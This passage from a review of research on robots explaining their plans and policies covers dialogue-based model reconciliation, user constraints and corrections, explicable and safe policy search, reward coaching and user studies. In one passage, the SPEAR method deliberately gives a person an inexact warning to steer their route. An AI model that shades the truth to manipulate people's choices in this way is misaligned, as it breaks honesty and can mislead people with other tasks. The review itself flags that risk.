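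This dialogue counts as a success, even though the robot never answered the last objection. A dialogue succeeds if the robot's arguments, once added to the human's set, entail everything the human asked about. To keep the set consistent, the human here gives up the belief that the cleaners are in the lobby and the rule that boxes block the door.

Vasileiou et al. can defend this because the set represents what the human thinks the robot knows. The colleague can understand that the robot believes the cleaners left by the corridor door without believing it themselves. The paper also proves that every dialogue that ends is successful, but this means only that the robot has supplied enough statements, not that a person would follow them. The robot has just heard a good reason to think the cleaners are still in the lobby, but it will go that way regardless.

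### Do people learn more from a dialogue?

The first tests were simulations with sets of 200 to 800,000 statements. They measured how similar the human's set became to the robot's, both in the statements it contained and in the simple facts that followed from them. Dialogue increased the similarity more than a single explanation in 62 of the 64 conditions, although the paper calls the advantage consistent. With the largest sets and the most conflict, the gains were 67.6 and 37.8 per cent.

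This measure favours dialogue because a single explanation is designed to transfer as few statements as possible. The dialogue with the largest gain also took 556 moves, far more than a person would tolerate.

The second test involved 97 people and a fictional household robot called Roomie, which appeared to be disconnected from the internet. One group got a single explanation based on what the introduction had told them and couldn't ask anything further. The other group could choose from four questions or objections and stop whenever they liked. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about what was wrong with Roomie.

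| Group | People | Correct answers out of 4 | Satisfaction out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, one question asked | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, more than one question asked | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant. But each question had four answer options, so guessing would give an average score of 1, and the people who got the single explanation scored much lower than that. The test covered four faults: a hardware lock, an expired licence, a low battery and an outdated app. People who asked more questions received more information about these faults. The study therefore shows that follow-up questions can make up for a first explanation that leaves too much out, but not that arguing works better than one longer message with the same facts. The last two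 rows are also hard to compare, because participants chose how many questions to ask.

### When the user's alternative is better

A person who disagrees with a plan may have noticed something the planner missed. In their work on model restrictions, Krarup and colleagues let the user propose an alternative and have the planner calculate its plan cost, without assuming in advance that either the user or the planner is right.

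The user's question adds a constraint φ to the planning model Π, giving a new model Π × φ. In one example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to deliver two pallets. The user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, despite driving past it early in the plan. The program adds a new fact, "Tom has loaded the second pallet", to the goal. Only Tom's loading action can make this fact true, so the planner has to include it. The new plan takes 23.5 units of time and the original takes 20.0, which gives the user a reason to accept the original.

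The answer isn't always this helpful. When the user asked why Tom hadn't prepared a certain shelf, the planner sent Tom to prepare it and then continued as before. The new plan met the constraint, but the user learned little about whether the shelf could have been useful. Krarup and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the requested action must contribute to the goal.

Sometimes the alternative is better than the original plan. In tests with randomly generated questions, adding one constraint shortened a plan from 256 units of time to 171. The planner hadn't found the best plan within its time limit, and the constraint led it to a better one. The user should then keep the alternative, even though nothing was wrong with the planner's model.

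The user may also have preferences that nobody put in the model. Users can bring these into the plan by adding constraints. They can stop at the original plan or any of the alternatives, or conclude that their own idea is better than all of them. In another series of tests, the planner could still solve 20 of 30 problems within five minutes after twelve constraints had been added one after another. Users in the group's own study asked about five questions on average.

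However, a constraint can only rule plans out. Every plan for Π × φ must also work in Π, so the user can't use a constraint to correct an error in the robot's model that makes a good plan look impossible. If someone has moved the boxes but the model still has the corridor blocked, a user who asks the robot to use the corridor will only be told that no such plan exists. The constraints also apply only to the current problem, so the user's preferences don't carry over to the next one.

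### When the robot is wrong about the room

Besch and colleagues' wheelchair-mounted arm lets the user correct facts as well. The robot can easily get these wrong, because its camera may miss an object or it may record an open microwave as closed. The user, sitting next to it, can often see what is correct.

The process starts when the user asks why the robot can't do something. A language model picks out the action and the object, even if the user's words differ from the robot's. For example, it can match a "greenish cup" to an object that the robot calls "green_mug". It then looks for the source of the disagreement in four steps:

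1. Does the robot know this kind of object at all?
2. Can it already perform the action? If so, there is no real disagreement, and the robot says that the action is possible.
3. Has it detected the object in the current scene?
4. Is a missing precondition blocking the action? If not, the robot concludes that nobody has trained it to do this.

The robot stops at the first step that explains the problem and tells the user.

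The user can then accept the explanation or reject it. If they say "But the microwave is open!", the robot changes its record and can continue the task. If the disagreement is about a missing object, the language model, which can also interpret images, searches the camera image for it. If it finds the object, it suggests how to move the wheelchair so that the robot's normal detection system can see it too. If it finds nothing, or if moving doesn't help, the robot adds the object to its record anyway, and the user steers the arm towards the object to show where it is.

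The robot therefore gives the user's statements priority over its camera data. That makes sense when the user can see the table and is guiding the arm one action at a time, but it would make less sense for the rescue commander in the earlier examples, who is outside the building with an old map. The robot also can't learn a new skill or a new type of object this way, because an expert usually has to add those. If a user says the Fetch can drive with its arm out, the robot should still correct them.

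Letting the user overrule the robot creates the opposite risk to the one in the lobby. If the user is wrong about the microwave, the robot records a false fact, and its arm might then reach for an opening that isn't there. In Besch and colleagues' system, the robot checks the camera picture when the user says an object is present, but accepts a correction about an object's state without a similar check.

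## Learned policies: meeting expectations and explaining behaviour in reinforcement learning

The wheelchair-mounted arm can tell its user which precondition is missing because somebody wrote the preconditions down. Many robots instead learn by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. At each step, the robot is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, a number such as +100 for reaching a goal or −1 for each second that passes. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. The robot gradually learns a policy (a rule for choosing an action in every state) that gives a high return on average.

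A robot that follows a learned policy has no written plan to compare with the one a person expects. The same policy can produce different runs because the next state often depends partly on chance, and the person may also consider several runs likely. The policy may be a neural network, in which case the robot has no list of preconditions to consult when asked for an explanation.

### Learning what an observer expects

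*Explicable Policy Search* (Gong and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a drone in a strong wind that the observer doesn't know about. The observer expects the drone to fly almost straight to its destination, which the wind makes impossible. A wide curve is the most efficient route, but a zigzag stays closer to the expected line.

Their method looks for the policy that maximises

average return in M^R − λ · D(p_R ‖ p_H),

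where p_R gives the probability of each possible run under the robot's policy, p_H gives the probability that the observer would assign to it, and λ is the weight on meeting expectations. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p_R/p_H) over the robot's runs. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities match.

Suppose the office colleague expects the robot to use the corridor on 90 per cent of mornings and the lobby on the rest. D is 1.76 if the robot uses the lobby on 90 per cent of mornings, and 0.51 if it uses the lobby on half of them. If the robot always uses the corridor, D is 0.11, slightly above the 0 of a perfect match, because the robot is more regular than the colleague expects.

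The robot doesn't know p_H. It depends on what the observer thinks each action would lead to, T_H, and on which actions they expect, π_H. Learning the two separately would take a lot of data, so Gong and Zhang learn only their combination, a "surrogate reward":

u(s, a) = log T_H(s′ | s, a) + log π_H(a | s),

where s′ is the state that follows. They show people two short segments of behaviour and ask which is more expected. The model assumes that people choose segment 1 with probability

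e^{U₁} / (e^{U₁} + e^{U₂}),

where U₁ and U₂ are the sums of u over the two segments. If U₁ is 2 and U₂ is 1, this probability is 0.73. Training adjusts u until these probabilities fit people's answers. The robot then learns its policy with u, multiplied by λ, added to its ordinary reward.

The full objective also has two terms that reward entropy, or randomness. One favours varied actions, and the other favours places where the outcomes of actions are more random, because the robot's choices matter less there and its runs are more likely to match the observer's expectation. A designer might not want a robot to seek out such places, which can include icy ground.

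Combining T_H and π_H saves data, but like the rover's explicability score, u doesn't show which belief the robot would have to correct.

### Pits, ice and sand

Gong and Zhang first tested the method with simulated observers on four navigation tasks. The reward was 100 for reaching the goal and -100 for falling into a pit. In the first two tasks, the observer wrongly thought the robot was more likely to fall if it went near the pit. In the other two, the observer thought the robot would slip on ice but could easily cross sand. In fact, the robot was good on ice and got stuck on sand in the third task. In the fourth, it could cross sand with some extra penalty.

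The table shows the average return over 100 runs. Of the three baselines, one used only the task reward, one used only the observer's comparisons, and one learned a policy from each and multiplied the two policies' probabilities.

| Task | Explicable Policy Search | Task reward only | Comparisons only | Multiplied policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pit | 95.5 | 97.5 | 74.5 | 93.9 |
| 2. Pit | 94.1 | 95.7 | 23.3 | 95.6 |
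| 3. Ice and difficult sand | 96.8 | 94.5 | −50.8 | −178.8 |
| 4. Ice and passable sand | 92.4 | 93.3 | 26.5 | 90.1 |

With the new method, the robot took a detour around the pit in the first two tasks. It crossed the sand in the fourth task, as the observer expected, but not in the third, where it would have got stuck. Multiplying the policies failed in the third task because the two policies gave high probabilities to different actions. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09 for both actions.

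The new method also has the highest reported explicability score in every task, but these scores are hard to interpret. A negative divergence can't be above zero, yet the scores reach 94.9 and closely follow the returns, so they may include the return. With the return subtracted, the new method would still score higher than training on the task reward alone in all four tasks. In the third and fourth, however, the policies trained only on comparisons would score higher than the new method, as one might expect, since they are trained only to match the observer.

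### Braking on a slippery road

The user study tested a false belief that real people hold. A simulated car is driving on a sleety day when the car in front suddenly slows. Steering into the other lane is safer than braking because the road is slippery.

Gong and Zhang recruited 15 people online to compare segments of driving and excluded one who failed a check. Twelve of the other 14 expected the car to brake effectively on sleet. Gong and Zhang attribute this to availability bias, the tendency to overestimate the likelihood of what comes easily to mind, since people mostly drive in normal conditions.

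Eleven other people then watched the trained cars and rated them from 1 to 10.

| Training | Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable Policy Search | Brakes, then changes lane | 7.6 |
| Comparisons only | Brakes and gets dangerously close | 5.9 |
| Task reward only | Changes lane immediately | 5.0 |

The difference among the three was significant (p = 0.037), but the test treated all 33 ratings as independent even though each person gave three. The paper doesn't report a test of whether the top-rated car differed significantly from either of the others. The ratings measured how much people liked the driving, which is not quite the same as whether they expected it.

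The car that learned only from comparisons shows the danger of meeting expectations. Its trainers expected it to brake because they were mistaken about the road. Explicable Policy Search avoided this problem in the driving task, but in the navigation tasks Gong and Zhang had to choose λ by hand, and a high enough λ can make any expected behaviour worthwhile.

### When the expected behaviour is unsafe

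*Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2024) describes a robot arm that hands a box to a person. The person expects the robot to put the box at location A, which is close to them but next to a cup. Knocking over an empty cup does no harm, but water from a full one could cause an electric shock, so the robot should then use location B, which is further away. The person may not realise that whether the cup is full matters, and a robot that puts too much weight on their expectation would still choose A.

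The method therefore sets a limit instead of a weight. It looks for a policy π that maximises the return in the mental model, subject to

V^π(s) ≥ δ · V*(s) for every state s,

where V^π(s) is the average return from state s in the robot's own model, V*(s) is the best possible return from there, and the designer chooses δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, the robot may give up at most a tenth of its best return. The condition covers every state, so it holds wherever the robot starts and throughout the task.

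(The formula assumes positive returns. If the best return were −10, a δ of 0.9 would require at least −9, and no policy would qualify.)

Because of this limit, there may be no single best policy. Suppose a robot carries mail back and forth between the mail room and an office. On each trip it can take its own best route or the route people expect. Its own route is worth 6 in the robot's model and 3 in the mental model. The expected route is worth 5 in the robot's model and 6 in the mental model. Each trip counts half as much as the one before. The best return in the robot's model is 12, so δ = 0.85 requires a return of at least 10.2 in that model, whether the robot starts from the mail room or the office.

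| Route out, route back | Return in M^R from mail room, office | Return in M_h^R from mail room, office | Within the bound? | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, own | 12.0, 12.0 | 6, 6 | Yes | No |
| Expected, own | 10.7, 11.3 | 10, 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Own, expected | 11.3, 10.7 | 8, 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Expected, expected | 10.0, 10.0 | 12, 12 | No | Excluded |

A policy is Pareto-optimal here if no other policy within the bound does at least as well in the mental model from every state and better from at least one. The second and third policies are both Pareto-optimal because each is better from a different starting state. Lowering δ to 0.8 would bring the last policy within the bound, and it would then be the only Pareto-optimal one. Raising δ to 0.9 would leave only the first policy.

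### Finding all the policies or just one

Both search methods first discard any action that would break the bound even if the agent took it only once and then acted optimally, since no acceptable policy could include it.

The exact method starts with the robot's optimal policy and changes one action at a time, moving towards policies with lower returns in the robot's model. It stops searching a branch once a policy violates the bound, and it keeps every policy that no other beats in the mental model. In the mail example, it would try the second and third policies, reject the fourth, and output the two Pareto-optimal ones.

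The greedy method also starts with the robot's optimal policy, but it makes any change that improves the return in the mental model without breaking the bound. It stops when no such change is left. In the mail example, it would switch to the expected route out, be unable to switch the route back as well, and output the second policy.

The greedy method is much faster than the exact method. One test used a grid beside a cliff, with 16 states and four actions in each, which gives more than four billion policies. The robot could safely walk along the edge, but the person thought it might slip. At δ = 0.9, the exact method evaluated about 149,000 policies in 90 minutes and found three that were Pareto-optimal. The greedy method evaluated 19 policies in less than a second.

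Hanni and colleagues state that the greedy method always returns a Pareto-optimal policy, but this doesn't seem to hold in general. Suppose people care less about the route back, so the expected route back is worth only 4 in the mental model. If the greedy method starts with the route back, it switches to the expected one and then can't change the route out. The resulting policy's returns in the mental model are 6.7 from the mail room and 7.3 from the office, whereas changing only the route out would have given 10 and 8.

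Larger problems are handled by grouping similar states and making the robot take the same action throughout each group. This reduced a cave with 2,116 states to 15 groups. The guarantees then depend on whether one action suits every state in a group. The exact method found 197 Pareto-optimal policies in the cave at δ = 0.9, so the designer needed another rule to choose among them, in this case the robot's average distance from a monster.

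They also tried the greedy method on a physical robot that had to bring a napkin to a dining table where a vase was in the way. The robot's best plan was to leave the napkin beside the vase, but the user expected it next to their plate. At δ = 0.85, the robot drove round to the user's side first. At δ = 0.80, it moved the vase.

### Does a high return mean that a policy is safe?

Hanni and colleagues assume that unsafe behaviour has a low return in the robot's model. This is reasonable if accidents are likely or their penalties are very large. But a return is an average, so a policy with a small chance of a serious accident can still meet the bound.

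Suppose a successful handover earns a reward of 100 and a spill incurs a penalty of 1,000. If placing the box at A has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a spill, the average return is 100 − 5 = 95. With δ = 0.9 and a best return of 100, the bound is 90, so it admits A. It would also exclude a safe policy whose slowness reduced its return to 85. The designer could increase the penalty for a spill, but then the safety of the policy would depend on choosing the penalty well, much as it earlier depended on λ.

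Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, accept that safety and task performance don't always go together and give each its own limit. Their method maximises the return from the surrogate reward u, subject to

- an average task return of at least d₀, and
- an average safety cost of at most d₁.

For example, a passenger may expect a car joining a motorway to merge as quickly as possible, while the car's task reward favours saving energy. A safety limit keeps the car away from other vehicles, but the car could still accelerate and brake hard to fit into a small gap. The limit on the task return discourages such driving because it wastes energy.

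This version also drops the entropy terms, so the robot aims for the most expected behaviour it can produce instead of matching how often the observer expects each alternative.

### Staying safe while learning

A robot that learns by trial and error can cause harm before it has a good policy. Hanni and colleagues therefore use constrained policy optimisation, which changes the policy in small steps. Each step improves explicability as much as possible while keeping the predicted task return and safety cost within their limits. If the current policy already breaks a limit, the next step aims only to reduce the violation. Constrained policy optimisation already had an efficient solution for problems with one limit, and Hanni and colleagues worked out an efficient solution for two limits.

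They tested this in simulation. In one task, a robot had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The simulated user didn't know about the hazards but thought some boxes were fragile.

| Training | Boxes | Hazardous areas |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | Pushed one | Not described |
| User's expectation only | Avoided | Entered |
| Weighted sum of both | Avoided | Entered |
| Safe Explicable Policy Search | Avoided | Avoided |

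The comparison shows that a safety limit matters, but the other methods were given no information about safety costs, so nothing in their training led them to avoid the hazards. Policies trained only on the task reward also had high safety costs on average.

A second task tested the limit on task performance. The user expected the robot to press two buttons on its way to the goal. The robot pressed both without the limit but only the nearer one with it, because the longer detour would have reduced task performance too much. The results of both tasks are averages over three training runs.

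A physical robot arm then had to pass a cup to a user with a glass in the way. Moving straight to the expected place would have knocked the glass over, so the arm gently pushed the glass aside and put the cup near the user. The paper reports no user ratings, and it assumes the robot has already learned the surrogate reward.

The limits may conflict, in which case no policy satisfies both. Hanni and colleagues suggest relaxing the limit on task performance. They acknowledge that the safety limit applies only on average, so an individual run can break it during or after learning.

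One remedy they mention is a shield, a separate program that blocks unsafe actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds explanations to this approach. It defines the risk of a state as the probability of an accident within the next h steps if the robot acts as safely as possible. An action is safe if its risk is no more than a threshold ε. This gives three types of state in which no accident has happened yet:

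- In a safe state, every action is safe.
- In a critical state, only some actions are safe.
- In a dangerous state, no action is safe.

When the arm reaches across the table, the state might be safe if the glass is far away and critical if it is close. Telling the user that the state is critical would help explain why the arm suddenly avoids a direct route. But the classification comes from the robot's model alone, so it doesn't show whether the user already knew about the glass.

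### Explaining a black box in the user's words

An explanation of a learned policy needs terms that the user understands. In *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), users supply these terms. For each concept, such as "there is a skull on the left", a classifier learns from examples to tell whether the concept is true in a given state. The robot or game-playing program can keep its own internal representation, as long as the method can use its model to simulate the results of actions.

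One example comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a character has to reach a key. In the program's plan, which has a total cost of 20, the character jumps over a skull. The user suggests two alternatives, and each calls for a different kind of explanation.

The first is to walk left, straight through the skull. This fails, so the method looks for a missing precondition:

1. It lists the concepts that were false when the action failed. These might be "no skull on the left", "holding the key" and "on a ladder".
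2. It takes random walks from states in the plan or the user's alternative, and tests the same action in the states it reaches.
3. Whenever the action works, it removes any listed concept that was false in that state. If the character can walk left without the key and away from a ladder, only "no skull on the left" remains.
4. It tells the user that moving left requires this condition, which was false.

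If no concept remains, the user's vocabulary can't explain the failure. With too few tests, a concept may remain by coincidence. For example, if all the successful moves were on the lowest floor, "on the lowest floor" could look like a requirement. The method therefore calculates a confidence level for each explanation and gives the explanation only if that level is high enough.

The second alternative is to attack the skull, an action that the researchers added to the game. It works but costs too much. For any set of concepts, the method estimates the lowest cost of an action in the states where those concepts are true. It then looks for a few concepts that are enough to show that the user's alternative costs more than the program's plan. Here the explanation can be that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500, well above 20.

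This approach doesn't need the user's mental model, since the user's question shows which alternative they have in mind. It also doesn't need the many reactions required to train the message-choosing warehouse robot described earlier, although someone has to provide examples for the classifiers. If the user's alternative is as good as the plan, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the system could switch to it.

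They tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge* and versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and ran user studies of the explanations. The studies found that highlighting parts of the picture may not clear up a user's confusion. For example, a highlighted skull shows where the problem is, but not whether touching the skull is impossible or allowed but penalized.

### Correcting the reward that somebody else acts on

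Reward coaching reverses the roles described so far, with the robot watching a person act and helping them do better. An early version by Aaquib Tabrez and his colleagues estimates from a person's actions which parts of a task's reward function they know about. The robot can then tell them about a part they seem to have missed.

Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, extend this to larger problems with a method called SPEAR. Their main example is a person trying to leave a burning building without knowing where the fires are. SPEAR works in three stages:

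1. It estimates the person's reward function from their movements, including which exits they seem to know.
2. It simulates where they would go, adds up the true rewards, and marks the states responsible when the total falls too low.
3. It looks for a short message that covers all the marked states without putting the person off a good route.

The third stage is an optimisation problem. Each available phrase j has a cost c_j, such as its length, and x_j is 1 if the message includes the phrase and 0 if not. The method minimises

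Σ c_j x_j + L · Σ v_j x_j,

where v_j is the number of states on the good route that phrase j also covers, and L is a large penalty. Every marked state must be covered by at least one phrase in the message.

Suppose there are two fires in the central hallway. "The central hallway is on fire" scores 5 and doesn't affect the good route. "The north half is on fire" scores 4 but also covers two states on that route. If L, which is added for each of those states, is 1,000, the totals are 5 and 2,004, so the method chooses the first phrase because its total is lower. If every message affects the good route, the method looks for another route that is easier to describe.

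The chosen phrase isn't strictly true, because only part of the hallway is on fire. Tabrez and colleagues accept this, arguing that a visitor who doesn't know the building can use a rough description more easily than an exact one. Model reconciliation, by contrast, allows only corrections that are true in the robot's model. The exaggeration may be worthwhile in an evacuation, but it could mislead someone with a different task, such as a firefighter who needs to search the safe part of the hallway.

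SPEAR also assumes that people know what their actions will do and plan rationally, so that every mistake comes from having the wrong reward function. The drivers in Gong and Zhang's study knew that a collision was bad but were wrong about the brakes, so telling them that collisions are bad wouldn't have helped.

Tabrez and colleagues demonstrated the method with two robots. The first was clearing a table and treated everything on it as rubbish. The second saw the first reach for an energy drink and told it that throwing the drink away had a bad reward. The first robot then changed its policy. The robots represented the task differently, so they could not have just exchanged their reward functions.

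The evacuation experiment simulated people in buildings on a 25-by-25 grid, with 100 episodes per map. The reward was 100 for reaching an exit, −100 for a fire and −1 for each step. Returns rose substantially after the messages, even when people moved in an unintended direction 15 per cent of the time. The method could choose from nearly 10,000 phrases within 50 seconds, while an earlier method took one to two minutes to choose from ten.

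The simulated people understood every phrase and immediately changed their reward function to match. A real visitor might not know which hallway is the central one, or might not believe the robot.

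## Experiments with people: which explanations satisfied them and when they wanted one

Researchers have also tried explanations on people, mostly students and online workers, to test two assumptions behind model reconciliation. The first is that people want an explanation when a plan looks wrong to them. The second is that the best explanation is the shortest complete one.

### Students in the robot's place

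Chakraborti and colleagues ran two experiments with the search-and-rescue scenario, in which a robot works inside a damaged building and a commander outside has an old map. In the first, people played the robot. They saw the true map with a plan drawn on it, next to a teammate's faulty map. They had to mark changes on the faulty map to convince the teammate that the plan worked and was the best one.

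Twelve students did this for 12 plans each. Ten others did the same but were told to use as little information as possible. Data from five more, who had misunderstood the task, were removed. The researchers then sorted the explanations into the types from the Fetch example: plan patches, model patches and minimally complete explanations (MCEs). Their version of a plan patch shows that the plan works and rules out one particular alternative, but not every alternative.

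Without the extra instruction, most explanations were model patches, so people usually marked every difference between the maps. With it, most were MCEs. Plan patches were rare in both groups.

The researchers had expected people to leave out irrelevant details without being told to. They suggest that people didn't bother because the maps had few differences and there was no time limit.

The experiment shows which corrections people choose when they have to explain a plan by correcting a map, but not whether they would naturally explain plans this way, because the researchers had shown everyone how to mark the maps. Most participants agreed that the map changes were necessary, but they were less sure that they were sufficient, and many added written comments. Some compared the plan's cost with the cost of other routes. Some argued only against routes the teammate was likely to have in mind.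 Others left out changes the teammate could work out by watching, as the commander did in the earlier example when the robot opened a door.

### Can a commander use the corrections?

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander, using a mock control screen with no actual robot. The screen showed an old map and, on request, the robot's plan as a path across it. The researchers told participants that the robot's map might be different. Participants had to say whether the plan was optimal or merely good enough. They could first ask for an explanation, given as a set of changes to their map, or skip to the next plan.

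Participants played a game for money, receiving $10 with the chance to earn up to $10 more. A correct answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20, and each explanation deducted 5. Skipping didn't change the score. The researchers warned of a 400-point penalty for accepting a plan that couldn't work, although every plan did work.

Each participant saw 12 maps. On six of them, the robot presented its own best plan, and if the participant asked for an explanation, it gave an MCE, a model patch or a plan patch at random. On the other six, the robot could instead present an explicable plan with an empty explanation, or a compromise plan with a short one. The experiment didn't include minimally monotonic explanations (MMEs), which matter most over longer interactions.

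People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly drew the right conclusion from it. After an MCE or a model patch, the right conclusion was that the plan was optimal. On five of the maps (the paper gives four in one place), the plan patch showed only that the plan worked. People generally judged those cases correctly too, so they noticed that the explanation hadn't ruled out a better plan.

This tests understanding as well as satisfaction, but it has gaps. Somebody who answered "optimal" after every explanation would have been right with every MCE and model patch, so most of the evidence comes from the plan patches on those five maps. The paper also gives these results only for people who had asked for an explanation, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations improved their judgement. It reports no advantage of the MCE over the longer model patch.

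Most participants said afterwards that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand, and a majority strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased during the study. But the researchers didn't measure trust at the start or include a group without explanations, and the robot never presented a plan that failed. Trust might have grown just as much without explanations. Chakraborti and colleagues said in the abstract of a 2018 version of the paper that they would demonstrate how trust evolves during these interactions, but they dropped this from the 2019 abstract and left the question to future work.

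### When commanders asked for an explanation

According to the theory, a commander should ask for an explanation if and only if the plan looks suboptimal on their map. People asked for one in about a third of cases where the plan was optimal on their map. They didn't ask in around 40 per cent of cases where it was suboptimal, a figure cited earlier as evidence that people don't reason like planners.

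The scoring explains many of the unnecessary requests. A person who is sure to answer correctly after an explanation will score 50 − 5 = 45. A person who answers straight away, with probability p of being right, can expect

50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20.

Asking is therefore the better choice unless p is above 0.93, and the threat of losing 400 points is another reason to ask. Participants also knew that their map might be out of date. A route that looked perfect on it could still be poor, so they had reason to ask even when the plan didn't look odd. Chakraborti and colleagues likewise attribute these requests to the caution the game encouraged and to the effort of working out whether a plan is optimal.

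The missing requests are a bigger problem for the theory, because the game gave people every reason to ask. The researchers think people probably couldn't see that a better route existed on their map. Requests didn't become rarer over the session, which suggests that growing trust wasn't making people less inclined to ask.

Participants also differed in how often they asked about plans that looked suboptimal. The 2018 version shows two peaks in the distribution of request rates, one for a cautious group and one for a less cautious group, so an average rate describes neither group well.

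### Did people accept a compromise?

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* uses the same game to study MEGA's compromises between a detour and an explanation. The researchers measured how often people asked for an explanation, but didn't ask them whether they accepted the compromise or would have preferred something else.

The comparison covers the two maps that had all three types of plan. There were 54 responses, 13 to explicable plans, 12 to compromises and 29 to the robot's own best plan. People asked for an explanation 75 to 80 per cent of the time with the compromise and the robot's best plan, but almost a third of the time with the explicable plan.

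The researchers had predicted this, because the compromise and the robot's best plan both look suboptimal on the commander's map. But with only 12 responses to compromises, the study could easily have missed a real difference. "Almost a third" of 13 is only about four requests. The totals are also uncertain, because the paper reports 382 responses, but 27 people with 12 maps each would give at most 324.

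The result gives some support to explicable planning, since people asked less often when the robot did what they expected. It also shows that a compromise plan still needs an explanation, though a shorter one. The study doesn't show whether commanders would think the shorter explanation worth a longer route. The researchers also prepared the plans in advance, so the robot didn't choose between explaining and conforming in response to the person in front of it.

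The paper also acknowledges that people may find some solutions more useful than others with the same score. It cites a short 2019 report by Zahra Zahedi and her colleagues, *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types in Explanation as Model Reconciliation*, which investigated this for explanations of a fixed plan.

### Bad news first

The Fetch's explanation was easier to follow in one order than in the other. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* gives an example in which Amy suggests a trip to an outlet store to her friend Monica. Monica says that her car is ready, then that the rain will stop soon, and finally that the shops are closed for a holiday. By then Amy is already looking forward to the trip.

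In Amy's model, shopping costs 5, or 1 with a car and good weather. Going to the park costs 10, or 9 with a car and good weather. One way to measure the effort of each step is by how much it changes the cost of her best plan:

| Order | Cost of Amy's best plan | Total change |
|---|---|---|
| Car and weather, then the holiday | 5, 1, 9 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| The holiday, then car and weather | 5, 10, 9 | 5 + 1 = 6 |

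A progressive explanation is the order with the smallest total, so Monica should mention the holiday first.

*Order Matters* learns the measure of effort from people instead. It assumes that the effort of going from model M_i to M_{i+1} is a weighted sum of features:

ρ(M_i, M_{i+1}) = Σ θ_k ψ_k(M_i, M_{i+1}).

Some of the features ψ_k measure how much the best plan changes, for example in its cost or its actions. Others are specific to the task. The method finds the weights θ_k by inverse reinforcement learning, which uses people's behaviour, here the order in which they give explanations, to work out what they seem to be aiming for.

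In the first experiment, online workers played rescuers guiding someone out of an office building after an earthquake. They explained what had changed, such as a fire at a door, one item at a time. The researchers recruited 122 people and kept 93 responses. After training on 66 of these, the method matched 23 of the other 27. People therefore share some preferences about order when explaining, although this doesn't show that their preferred order is easier to follow.

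A second task tested this in a damaged nuclear plant laid out like a maze, with seven places that might be dangerous. The researchers first learned the weights from 21 people's explanations. New participants then received the warnings one by one, either in the learned order, in a random order, or in order of distance from the start. They had four minutes to find the best safe route. Afterwards, they filled in the NASA Task Load Index (TLX), a standard workload questionnaire.

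| Order | People with the correct route | Mental demand | Frustration | Overall workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 26 of 27 | 56.2 | 25.9 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 | 63.1 | 34.0 | 52.5 |
| By distance | 8 of 12 | 57.4 | 43.9 | 58.4 |

The learned order led to a significantly lower overall workload than the other two. The evidence that it improved performance is weaker. An exact test on the counts in the table gives p ≈ 0.25 for the difference between the learned and random orders, so it could easily be chance. The researchers also dropped 76 of the 163 people recruited, for failing a check or taking more than four minutes, and they don't report how many came from each group. If a confusing order slowed people down, these exclusions would have removed some of the people it confused most.

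The weights from the second task suggest that Amy's example measures the wrong thing. Two measures of change in the plan's actions had weights of 0.44 and 0.46, while change in its cost had a weight of only 0.04. The researchers suggest that the difference is due to the simple costs in the maze. They take the high weights as evidence that people revise their plan after every piece of information instead of waiting for the whole explanation. But the weights come from people who were giving explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about people receiving explanations.

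### Explaining each step when it comes up

A robot can also save each correction until the person needs it. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming*, spread the explanation over the time in which the robot carries out its plan. They give three methods for deciding what to say and when:

- The "plan prefix" method keeps the person's expected plan in line with everything the robot has done so far. It also makes sure that later corrections don't make earlier actions look wrong.
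- The "next action" method only makes the next action match. It assumes that a busy person won't look back.
- The "any prefix" method allows for several equally good plans. It is enough if one of the optimal plans in the person's model begins the way the robot's plan does.

The last method uses the person's current model to compare the cost of the best plan overall with the cost of the best plan that begins with the robot's actions so far. If the costs are equal, the robot can continue without a correction. Suppose the Fetch is about to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down, while the person expects it to skip the tucking. The best plan overall costs 3, and so does the best plan that begins with picking up the block, so the Fetch doesn't need to explain anything yet. The best plan that begins with picking up the block and tucking costs 4, so the Fetch should explain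 the arm rule just before it tucks.

To test the methods, the researchers recruited 150 online workers to supervise a simulated Mars rover. Participants watched it carry out 30 actions and marked the ones that seemed questionable. The researchers deliberately left some facts out of the introduction, including the rover's limited storage and the need to calibrate its camera for each target. Two of the actions were random mistakes that participants were supposed to catch. Participants also had to solve spatial puzzles, which made the task more demanding.

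Each person received one type of explanation. Two groups got an MCE, one all at once and the other in pieces spread at random over the plan. The table covers the 94 people whose responses the researchers kept.

| Explanation | Corrections in total | Actions marked as questionable | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCE, all at once | 5 | 7.3 | 80% |
| MCE, in random pieces | 5 | 8.8 | 75% |
| Plan prefix | 6 | 5.3 | 86% |
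| Next action | 5 | 5.3 | 85% |
| Any prefix | 3 | 4.9 | 87% |

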